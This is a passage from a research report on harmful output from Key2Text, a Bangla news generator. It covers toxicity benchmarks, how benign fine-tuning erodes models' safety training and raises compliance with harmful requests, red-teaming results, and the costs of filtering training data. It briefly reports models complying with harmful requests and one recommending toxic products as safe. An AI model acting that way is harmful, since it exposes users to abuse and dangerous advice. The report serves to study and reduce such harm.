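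Such long matches were rare. The average was under one character for every model, and after one pass the newspaper model's average (0.56 characters) was no longer than that of a general model of the same size (0.58). The 48-character match comes from a sentence about stock trades, and the model got the sum of money wrong. Ishihara and Takahashi report that the pattern occurred only once in the training data, but it reads like a formula from a daily market report, so the model may have learned it from several similar sentences.

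Repetition matters in fine-tuning too. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on invented documents, which they could not have seen before. At first the models almost never completed the documents exactly, but with repeated training they came to do so word for word. Key2Text's models made only two passes over their data, so exact memorisation is probably a minor source of harm there. The most likely exception is a notorious insult that many articles quoted. A Key2Text user who copies the keywords of a training text also supplies about 60% of the words, which leaves the model much less to remember than in the Japanese test.

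### What the base model leaves behind

Fine-tuning on clean text does not erase a vocabulary of insults. Before it converts its calculations into probabilities, the model gives each token a raw score z. If the training sentence continues with some other token, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of token a is

∂L/∂z(a) = q(a)

A training step on a clean sentence lowers a slur's score in proportion to the probability the model already gives the slur. If that probability is one in 100,000 in some ordinary context, the step barely lowers it. And where a context never occurs in the news data, such as an online quarrel, the fine-tuning loss does not depend on what the model would write there. Training may still change the model's behaviour in that context, because all contexts share the same parameters, but the loss does not direct the change towards less harmful text.

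Key2Text shows that what a model learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning on news. Its mT5 model can write a Bangla sentence from English keywords, although the fine-tuning data were in Bangla. It almost certainly learned English from the multilingual web text used in pretraining. Talukder and Shahariar also got both models to write regional dialect, though not very well, without fine-tuning either on dialect. If knowledge of English and dialect survived two passes over the news, knowledge of insults from the same web pages probably did too.

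Pretrained models can produce toxic text even from harmless or ambiguous prompts (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*).

### No refusal to fall back on

Chatbots often decline to write an insult because their developers fine-tuned them on requests paired with good answers, including refusals. This is called instruction tuning. Key2Text had no such examples. Its training data pairs 2 million lists of keywords with newspaper texts, whatever the keywords are. The ideal model matches the frequencies in its data, so it gives a refusal a probability of practically zero.

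*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured how much developers' tuning affects toxicity and how easily further fine-tuning undoes that effect. The study covered 28 small open models, which are now old. It used 2,400 English prompts: 1,000 random ones from a standard collection, 1,000 from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model continued every prompt at temperature 0, and a continuation counted as toxic if a hate speech classifier scored it above 0.5.

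The team then fine-tuned the developers' instruction-tuned versions on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They made one pass over it with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added parameters. The table shows the share of toxic outputs at each stage. Microsoft has not released the base versions of its Phi models.

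| Model | Base model | Tuned by its developer | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in every model except Llama-2, where it fell by too little to be credible. (The fall is 0.1 percentage points in the paper's text but 0.5 in its table.) The rates are high because so many of the prompts were themselves toxic. On the random prompts, Gemma-2B's toxicity rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

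Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may lose their developers' safety tuning, which should return them towards the base model's rate of harmful text. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B did almost exactly that, but Gemma-2B went well past its base rate. Alternatively, the models may be learning the patterns in the new data, which should bring them all to a similar rate. After fine-tuning on Dolly, their rates ranged from 5.8% to 8.8%, a narrower range than the 0.6% to 6.3% they started from. Six models are too few to choose between these explanations, and both could be partly right.

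The team also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. On the severe prompts, a Chinese version of Llama-3.1 was more toxic than the official model (10.2% against 7.2%), and a German version was less toxic (5.7%). Across all prompts, neither difference was credible.

Later work mostly measures compliance, or how often a model does what a harmful request asks. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on Dolly and on a similar English dataset, leaving out anything related to safety. Compliance with 440 harmful requests rose substantially in every case. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

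Fraser and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose far less. This suggests that the new content causes most of the rise in compliance, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. On requests for hate speech, the toxicity of the answers clearly increased in the Mistral model but changed much less in Llama, so complying did not always mean using foul language. Fraser and colleagues call both starting models instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise in compliance may just be the models learning to follow requests.

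*DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, models' internal activations still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the models' tendency to comply had grown. This is evidence against the idea that models forget what is harmful. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning in a new language can also weaken a chat model's safety training, although the effect varies by model and language and is sometimes the opposite.

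Key2Text had no safety training to lose, so these studies apply to it only in part. Its starting point resembles the base models in the table, and fine-tuning on edited news may well have made its ordinary output milder than that of the web-trained models it was built on. The Dolly results are still a warning to its developers that harmless training data do not guarantee harmless output.

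## How often do such models produce harmful text?

Nobody seems to have published a rate of harmful output for Bangla Key2Text or any other generator trained on news in a low-resource language. Existing rates are for general models, mostly in English and other languages with plenty of data, and they depend heavily on the prompts, the scoring and the number of attempts.

### How researchers turn scores into a rate

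The usual test gives the model a prompt, which is the opening of a sentence or document. The model samples k continuations, and a classifier gives each one a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The classifier is nearly always Perspective API, a free Google service that closes at the end of 2026, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A continuation normally counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

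If t(i, j) is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two most common measures are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σ max t(i, j)

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with at least one t(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / N

where the maximum is over the k continuations of a prompt and the sum is over all prompts. Here is an invented example with three prompts and k = 4.

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest |
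|---|---|---|
| "The weather on Friday" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "The referee walked off" | 0.10, 0.20, 0.62, 0.16 | 0.62 |
| "The crowd shouted that" | 0.30, 0.45, 0.91, 0.22 | 0.91 |

The expected maximum toxicity is the mean of the last column, (0.12 + 0.62 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.55. The toxicity probability is 67%, because two of the three prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. But only 2 of the 12 continuations (17%) are toxic, and the average score is 0.28. The 17% is the most relevant figure for somebody who asks for one sentence at a time.

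Both of the common measures rise with k. If every continuation has the same probability p of being toxic, the toxicity probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that writes something toxic 1% of the time gets 1% with one continuation per prompt, 10% with ten and 22% with 25. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, used a single continuation per prompt, while the original work used 25, so nobody should compare their toxicity probabilities directly. For BanglaT5 with beam search, k makes no difference at all, since the same keywords always produce the same sentence.

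The names of the measures can mislead too. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) defines toxicity probability as an average score, and reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 for Gemma 7B on toxic prompts. An average score can't be higher than the average of the highest scores, so presumably the definition is a mistake and the 98.41% is toxicity probability as usually defined.

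### GPT-2 and its training text

This kind of test goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked from Reddit. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt and had five models each write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. GPT-2's results were as follows.

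| Prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

The 48% is the chance of at least one toxic text in 25. Solving the formula above for p gives about 1.6% per text with no prompt. For the non-toxic prompts it gives 2.6%, which is a minimum because some prompts produce toxic text more often than others, and a second or third toxic continuation of the same prompt does not raise the toxicity probability. GPT-2 is obsolete as a general model, but the version tested, with roughly 117 million parameters, is closer in size to the Key2Text models than any current chatbot is.

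Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training text for toxicity. Of its roughly eight million documents, 4.3% were toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the same collection, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. News sites with lower published ratings for factual reliability tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (rank correlation −0.35). At least 272,000 of GPT-2's training documents came from sites with low or mixed reliability. A developer who is short of text and adds every available news site is therefore likely to add some toxic text too.

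One of the five models, CTRL, has a setting that makes it write like Wikipedia. With no prompt, this setting clearly reduced toxicity. With non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was still 44%, not much lower than GPT-2's 48%. CTRL had also learned from the open web, as Key2Text's mT5 had. Gehman and colleagues find the 44% surprising in a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but they describe it as the same CTRL model that writes web text under another setting.

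### Prompts in 17 languages

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, extended the method to all the languages that Perspective then supported. They collected 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages, by searching more than 100 million web documents and splitting the ones they chose in half. The prompts average about 400 tokens, much longer than the original ones. In nine of the languages, toxic text made up less than 0.01% of the mC4 pages they sampled, because of mC4's bad-words filter, so they added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts. Hindi was not among the nine, so the filter probably worked less well in Hindi.

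Researchers tested 62 models on a subset of 5,000 prompts per language, generating ten continuations per prompt. For the multilingual models, they grouped the languages by how much data each has. The table gives average toxicity scores for three of the six models.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| bloomz-7b1 | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |
| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
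| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity falls as language resources increase. All six models had their highest average toxicity in the low-resource group, but three had their lowest in the middle group. GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxicity probability was almost the same in high-resource languages (26.4%) as in low-resource ones (27.1%).

The low-resource group also seems to be very small. Jain and colleagues took their groups from a published scale that runs from 0 to 5, and called class 3 "low". Another team's table of the same scale lists only one of the 17 languages, Indonesian, in class 3, and lists Hindi in class 4. It also lists Chinese in class 1, which must be a mistake. If that table is otherwise right, their finding about low-resource languages applies only to Indonesian. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not cover truly low-resource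 languages, because they lacked tools to score the output.

The effect of model size was clearest in Pythia, a family of English models that share the same training data. Toxicity rose with size from 70 million parameters, the smallest model, and levelled off near 2.8 billion. The Key2Text models are in the range where a smaller model might be slightly less toxic. But across base models from different families, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015, so training data probably matters far more than size.

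### Prompts that native speakers wrote and judged

Translated prompts can miss what offends people locally. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) therefore had a professional translator for each language adapt about 1,000 of the original English prompts, replacing American references with local ones where necessary. For most languages they added 50 to 100 new prompts that contain no swearing, are hard to translate into English and could lead to something offensive to a native speaker. In Thailand, for example, a plain question about a monarch's role might do so. Three annotators per language then judged the texts for toxicity and seven more specific harms, such as insults and sexual content. Their agreement averaged 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

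RTP-LX covers 28 languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Thai, but not Bangla, Sinhala or Tagalog. Swahili is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. de Wynter and colleagues mainly tested whether models can recognise toxic text, so their results do not show how often models produce it. Other researchers have used the prompts to measure that, but *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used only 17 of the languages, because Perspective could not score the rest, including Swahili.

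The choice of prompts can double the measured failure rate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on both collections. In English, the model's failure rate was 2.31% with the RTP-LX prompts and 4.75% with those of Jain and colleagues. In Italian, the rates were 3.51% and 8.43%. Both collections contain far more toxic prompts than ordinary users would type, so these figures don't measure the failure rate in everyday use.

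### Newer tests in Bangla and African languages

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, only seven of which focus on low-resource languages. Bangla is better served than most, with two dedicated benchmarks from 2026, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bangla is also one of the 12 languages in LinguaSafe (2025). Benchmarks still don't cover much of sub-Saharan Africa. For Hausa, Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 case study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. This is a serious failure, but a case study like this doesn't show how often such failures happen.

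Most available figures come from tests in which researchers asked chatbots for harmful content. Mustafa and Wu cite one benchmark on which the safety score fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili, and another in which low-resource languages drew harmful answers about three times as often as high-resource ones. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) prompted models to write toxic tweets in the languages of Singapore, including Malay and Tamil. Even the safer models produced toxic text 4.62% to 44.95% of the time. These tests measure how often a chatbot fails to refuse, so their results cannot be applied to Key2Text, which was never trained to refuse.

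A developer could adapt the older kind of test by extracting keywords from the prompts. But a keyword normally reappears in Key2Text's output, so a slur in the input would raise the score even if the model added nothing offensive. The developer would have to report such inputs separately.

### The same text, scored again

Perspective's scores for the same text have changed a great deal over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original English prompts with a newer version in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but its figures give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

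Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between models on HELM, a public benchmark that had scored different models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place out of 37, although its text had not changed. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat such a check.

Translation can also affect toxicity scores. *Aya Model* (2024) translated a set of harmless English prompts and found that Perspective consistently rated more of them toxic in some languages than in others. Word order may be part of the reason, since the first half of an English sentence can contain different information from the first half of its Korean translation. A model tested on these prompts could look worse in Korean than in English because of the prompts themselves rather than the text it generates.

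Even a stable score is hard to convert into a rate when harm is rare. Gehman and colleagues read 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. They treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic. However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google normalised the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. If a score s is correct for such a collection, then for a generator whose true rate is r the odds should be

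s/(1 − s) × r/(1 − r)

If 1% of the texts are actually toxic, the odds that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic are 9 × 1/99, or about 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%. This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Google's collection, which is doubtful for Bangla news, but it shows how counting high scores can greatly exaggerate a low rate.

### What a small team could learn by reading

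Without a trustworthy classifier, a small team can still have native speakers read the output. Suppose they read n outputs, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 1,000 outputs contains no harmful text, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 harmful texts per million. One person reading at ten seconds per output could check that sample in less than three hours.

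The limit rises quickly if the readers do find something.

| Harmful texts in 1,000 outputs | Highest plausible rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |

A single disputed sentence can change the limit by more than half. Disputes are likely, because trained annotators for RTP-LX agreed only moderately well and news also contains quoted insults, which are hard to classify. The readers would need to decide beforehand whether a sentence like "The minister called the strikers dogs" counts as harmful or, better, record it in a separate category.

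A sample of 1,000 outputs is enough to rule out a very high rate of harmful text, but it is far too small to test most improvements. If a filter halved the rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, the team would expect five harmful texts without the filter and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to read about 9,400 outputs from each version.

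### Why random keywords understate the problem

All of these calculations describe the average rate for a random sample of inputs. But harm is likely to be concentrated in a few topics, as with the invented sect. Suppose that 1% of keyword lists contain something sensitive, such as the name of a persecuted minority, and that 5% of the outputs for these lists are harmful. For all other lists the rate is 0.001%. The overall rate is then

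0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.001% ≈ 0.051%

A user who writes about the minority gets a harmful sentence one time in 20, but a team that reads 1,000 random outputs has a 60% chance of finding nothing harmful. Only about ten of those outputs would be on sensitive topics, and ten harmless outputs are compatible with a true rate of harm on those topics as high as 26%.

For base models, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation. Harmless-looking prompts can also produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 prompts that led all five of their unmodified models to write something scoring at least 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some of the harmless ones ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". In a news generator, keywords like "shouted" or "slogan" might have a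 similar effect by leading the model to invent a quotation.

The team would learn more by choosing 500 keyword lists on sensitive topics and reading those outputs separately. In the example above, they would expect about 25 harmful texts, enough to estimate the rate for these topics at roughly 3% to 7%. To calculate an overall rate, they would also need to know how often users enter such keywords. A newsroom in Dhaka will probably do so more often than a primary school.

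## Can the training data be cleaned, and at what cost?

A small team can clean the newspaper texts it uses for fine-tuning, but not the web text its base model was already trained on by someone else. Filtering with a word list takes the least effort, but on news it would probably delete hundreds of harmless texts for every harmful one. More careful methods need labelled text, a larger language model or many hours of reading.

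### Word lists

The public list of obscenities used for C4 is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The stock photo company wrote it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions, a much lower-stakes use than filtering a language model's training data. It covers 27 languages, including Hindi and Filipino, but not Bangla or Sinhala. Unless Xue and colleagues added words of their own, the bad-words rule in mC4 therefore did not filter out abuse in Bangla script.

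A volunteer successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, has more than 50,000 entries in 75 languages. It still has no Bangla or Sinhala, and its maintainers ask native speakers to review the lists. Toxicity-200, a set of lists from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, does include Bangla. But a list is of little use without a reliable way to split the text into words, which is why Costa-jussà and colleagues had to leave Bangla out of their translation study.

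Inflection is another difficulty. The 75-language collection has 12,639 entries for Polish and 343 for Czech, a related language with similar grammar. The Polish file includes grammatical variants, which probably explains most of the gap. Bangla nouns also take endings: *kukur* is "dog", *kukurer* is "of the dog" and *kukurke* is "to the dog". A list with only *kukur* misses the other two. Searching for the word inside longer words would catch them, but this method also flags harmless words, such as "assembly" because it contains "ass".

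Spelling varies too, especially when people type Bangla in Latin letters. The 75-language collection adds a Latin transcription to words in other scripts, but a single transcription won't match every spelling in use.

Some words on a blocklist also have innocent meanings. *Mal* is the ordinary Bangla word for goods and also a crude word for a woman. *Razakar* is a political insult in Bangladesh but also the name of a militia from the 1971 war, so blocking it would delete reports of war crimes trials. English lists have the same weakness. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two of them over English web pages in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). "Dick" was among the five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list, and "married to" was among the top five for a list of supposed hate terms.

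### Translated lists

A team without a list of toxic phrases in a language can translate one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *MDIA* for a collection of Reddit conversations in 46 languages. They gathered 100 toxic English phrases, translated them with Google Translate and removed every comment that contained any of the translations, which eliminated 22.5% of their dialogues.

That share is suspiciously large. The Shutterstock list removed under 8% of the pages in C4, even though those pages are far longer than Reddit comments and so have more chances to match. Reddit may be ruder than the average web page, but literal translation probably caused some of the removals, since a translated insult can easily turn into an everyday word for a female dog or a metal fastener. Zhang and colleagues write that a human evaluation in several languages showed the filter was effective at removing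 toxic comments, but they give no figure for the harmless comments it removed.

The method is nearly free and works for any language with a translation system. But the list will never include insults that have no English equivalent, such as *razakar*.

### Lists of web addresses

Another kind of blocklist contains web addresses instead of words, so spelling and grammar don't matter. Version 22.01 of OSCAR, described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), uses a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses that schools normally use to control internet access. The list's maintainer updates it two or three times a week. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address itself.

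These lists cover some languages better than others. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) found that the schools' list included only some Japanese sites. The paper therefore added a rule that blocks any site where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeds 0.005, presumably one page in 200. The threshold is deliberately strict, and the paper acknowledges that it blocks many harmless sites.

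An address list is useless for an archive that comes from one newspaper. The Japanese rule would be worse, because a paper that reports many court cases could easily exceed the limit of one page in 200 and be removed entirely.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs a collection of bad text. The developer trains a small model on it and then measures how well that model predicts each new page. For a page of n words, the perplexity is

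PP = P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

so a model that gives every word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. A low value means that the page resembles the bad text, and the filter removes it. The more common version trains the model on Wikipedia and removes pages with a high perplexity.

In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained language models on English pages that OSCAR had tagged as adult. With 14 megabytes of adult text, the best macro F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, averaged over both classes) was 78.4%. With 140 megabytes, it was 99.97%, at a perplexity threshold of 13.51. The filter takes only about 50 seconds per gigabyte.

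The second score is implausibly good. A perplexity of 13 is extremely low for a model that only counts short sequences of words, and suggests that many of the test pages were near copies of training pages, as adult spam often is. The filter caught only 4 of the 31 pages tagged as adult in a file that had supplied none of the training pages. (The published table appears to have swapped its columns for false positives and false negatives.) It also flagged 1,225 untagged pages. Jansen and colleagues regard these as newly discovered harmful text, but they don't report how many were harmful.

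They suggest that the method could work for 35 languages in OSCAR. OSCAR has 11 megabytes of adult-tagged text in Bangla, less than was used to train the weaker English model, and 118 kilobytes in Sinhala. A model that counts words also treats *kukur* and *kukurer* as unrelated, so an inflected language probably needs more text than English does. Adult pages don't help find hate speech, so somebody would have to collect megabytes of hate speech examples.

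### Conditional-likelihood filters

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, avoid the need for examples by using a language model that has already read plenty of abuse. They write a few short statements of the views they want to remove, which they call trigger phrases. The model reads the beginning of a document d and estimates how likely each trigger phrase t would be as a continuation. The document's score is

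score(d) = max log P(t | d)

where the maximum is over all the trigger phrases. A racist slogan is an unlikely continuation of an article about rivers and a more likely one of a racist essay. Documents above a threshold go.

For a new language, this method requires a capable model and a native speaker to write the phrases, but no labelled data. It handles inflection and spelling better than a list does because the model processes the whole passage. But Ngo and colleagues needed a model with 1.5 billion parameters, because models with 128 and 355 million did not reliably find text related to the phrases. BanglaT5 has 247 million parameters. A developer could try one of the larger open models, but would first need to test how well it recognises abuse in Bangla.

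Eleven people checked the results by reading documents that the method proposed to remove or keep.

| Reader's label | Proposed for removal | Proposed for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Explains or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The method finds harmful documents far more often than chance, but most of the documents it flags for removal are harmless. If the first column describes the top tenth of documents, as Ngo and colleagues seem to mean, the recall is about 61%. Their final threshold was stricter and removed 3.7% of the data.

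A 355-million-parameter model trained on the filtered data was less toxic than one trained on data cleaned with a blocklist alone. Fine-tuning an existing model on the filtered data also reduced its toxicity, which is encouraging for small teams because they can usually afford only fine-tuning.

### Trained classifiers and current practice

A classifier is the most demanding filter, because people first have to label thousands of texts. It can learn inflected forms, odd spellings and context, but only if the labelled texts contain enough of them. It also has to work on the kind of text it will filter. Before Jansen and colleagues tried perplexity, they trained classifiers on tweets, which achieved F1 scores of about 90% on other tweets. On ordinary web pages, they labelled 75% to 79% of documents harmful. A Bangla classifier trained on Facebook comments might do as badly on newspaper articles.

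Developers of large models don't agree on one method for filtering harmful text from training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and found eight approaches. Four models, including Gemma and Qwen, used toxicity classifiers. The reports on ten others, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering for harm. Many descriptions are too vague to reproduce the filtering, and newer reports tend to disclose less than older ones.

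Dan and colleagues describe pipelines for multilingual data that combine language identification, quality filters and toxicity classifiers. They warn that the classifiers have to generalise across languages and can misread local idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the developers of the multilingual model BLOOM asked language communities to choose suitable websites. BanglaBERT's developers also relied on choosing decent sites. Choosing sites this way may still be the most practical method for a language without a good classifier.

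A quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a respectable source such as Wikipedia, is no substitute for a filter that targets harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one such quality filter kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the share of harmful text rose slightly.

### Whose text disappears

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of a blocklist's side effects. It compares C4 with a version made without the Shutterstock blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 21% of the text. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, and the removed ones were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

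In a sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist removed, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they came from a model trained on tweets, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. In Bangla, a blocklist written in Dhaka could disproportionately remove text in regional dialects if a word that is rude in the capital is normal elsewhere.

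Stranisci and Hardmeier identified well-known people in five samples of English web pages, about 100,000 pages each, and counted how many mentions of these people each filter deleted. "Post-colonial" in the table includes people from former colonies and certain minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
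| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hate-term list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters always affect women most, but this is clear for only three of the five. Perspective's results hardly differ between the groups, and the hate-term list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. A developer would also want some of the removals, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The filters often disagree; for example, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

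### What filtering does to the model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 English models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. In one set of experiments, they removed documents from C4 that scored above a given level on Perspective, then tested the models on questions unrelated to toxicity.

| Remove documents scoring above | Share of data left | Average change in question answering |
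|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The stricter filters led to less toxic output, but the models also became worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss in question answering may be due to having less data. The improvement in output may be somewhat exaggerated, because the study used Perspective both to choose the documents and to score the results.

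The source of the text also mattered. Books contained more profane, toxic and sexual language than any other domain, though a quality classifier rated them highly. Leaving them out reduced the combined measure of toxic generation by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. Well-edited prose can therefore be a source of harmful language, which is a risk to consider before adding novels to a news corpus.

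Some toxic training data may even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an unruly anonymous forum. They argue that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so developers can't suppress it without damaging something else. The table compares the average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, of models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, on the prompts from Gehman and colleagues.

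| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan was much more toxic without treatment, but much less toxic after preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Key2Text has had no such treatment, so the untreated result in the first row is the relevant one for models like it. The experiment also added the toxic text during pretraining in English, and it doesn't justify adding abuse to a Bangla fine-tuning set.

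### Filtering a newspaper archive

Ngo and colleagues found blocklisted words in 2.3% of the examples in the One Billion Word Benchmark, an English test set built from news. As a rough estimate, a Bangla blocklist that matched as often would remove about 60,000 of Key2Text's 2.6 million texts. If one text in 10,000 were harmful, or 260 in all, a list that caught every one would still delete about 230 harmless texts for each harmful one.

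Removing 2.3% of the data would hardly affect the model's average quality, but the losses would fall mostly on a few subjects, such as rape trials, domestic violence and attacks on religious minorities. If the list included "abused", it would remove the harmless sentence about the abused student in the Key2Text data. A women's organisation that later entered the keywords "rape", "court" and "verdict" would get worse sentences than a football club, because the training data would contain few proper reports of such cases.

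Deleting these reports can also defeat the purpose of the filter. If a is the share of abusive texts about some subject, R the filter's recall and F its false positive rate, the share of abusive texts after filtering is

a(1 − R) / [a(1 − R) + (1 − a)(1 − F)]

The invented sect from earlier has 20 abusive and 30 harmless texts, so the ideal model's rate of abuse is 40%. If a filter removes 15 of the abusive texts and none of the harmless ones, 5 of the remaining 35 texts are abusive, and the rate falls to 14%. But many of the harmless texts may be reports of attacks on the sect, full of violent words. If the filter also removes 20 of those, 5 of the remaining 15 texts are abusive, and the rate falls only to 33%. A developer who looked only at the filter's recall, which is 75% in both cases, would expect a far bigger improvement.

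The amount of text deleted also depends on whether the filter is applied to whole articles or to shorter pieces. Suppose that one word in 20,000 is on the list and that these words are scattered at random. A 15-word text then has a 0.075% chance of a match, and a 300-word article has a 1.5% chance, so filtering whole articles would delete about 20 times as much text. But once articles have been split, a quotation may no longer show who said it. It is probably best to flag the short texts and then judge each one in the context of its article.

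It is feasible for a native speaker to judge all 60,000 flagged texts. At five seconds each, the speaker could read them in about 83 hours and restore most of the court reports to the training data. Doubtful cases would take longer, since the speaker would also check the surrounding article.

### Dropping, masking or tagging

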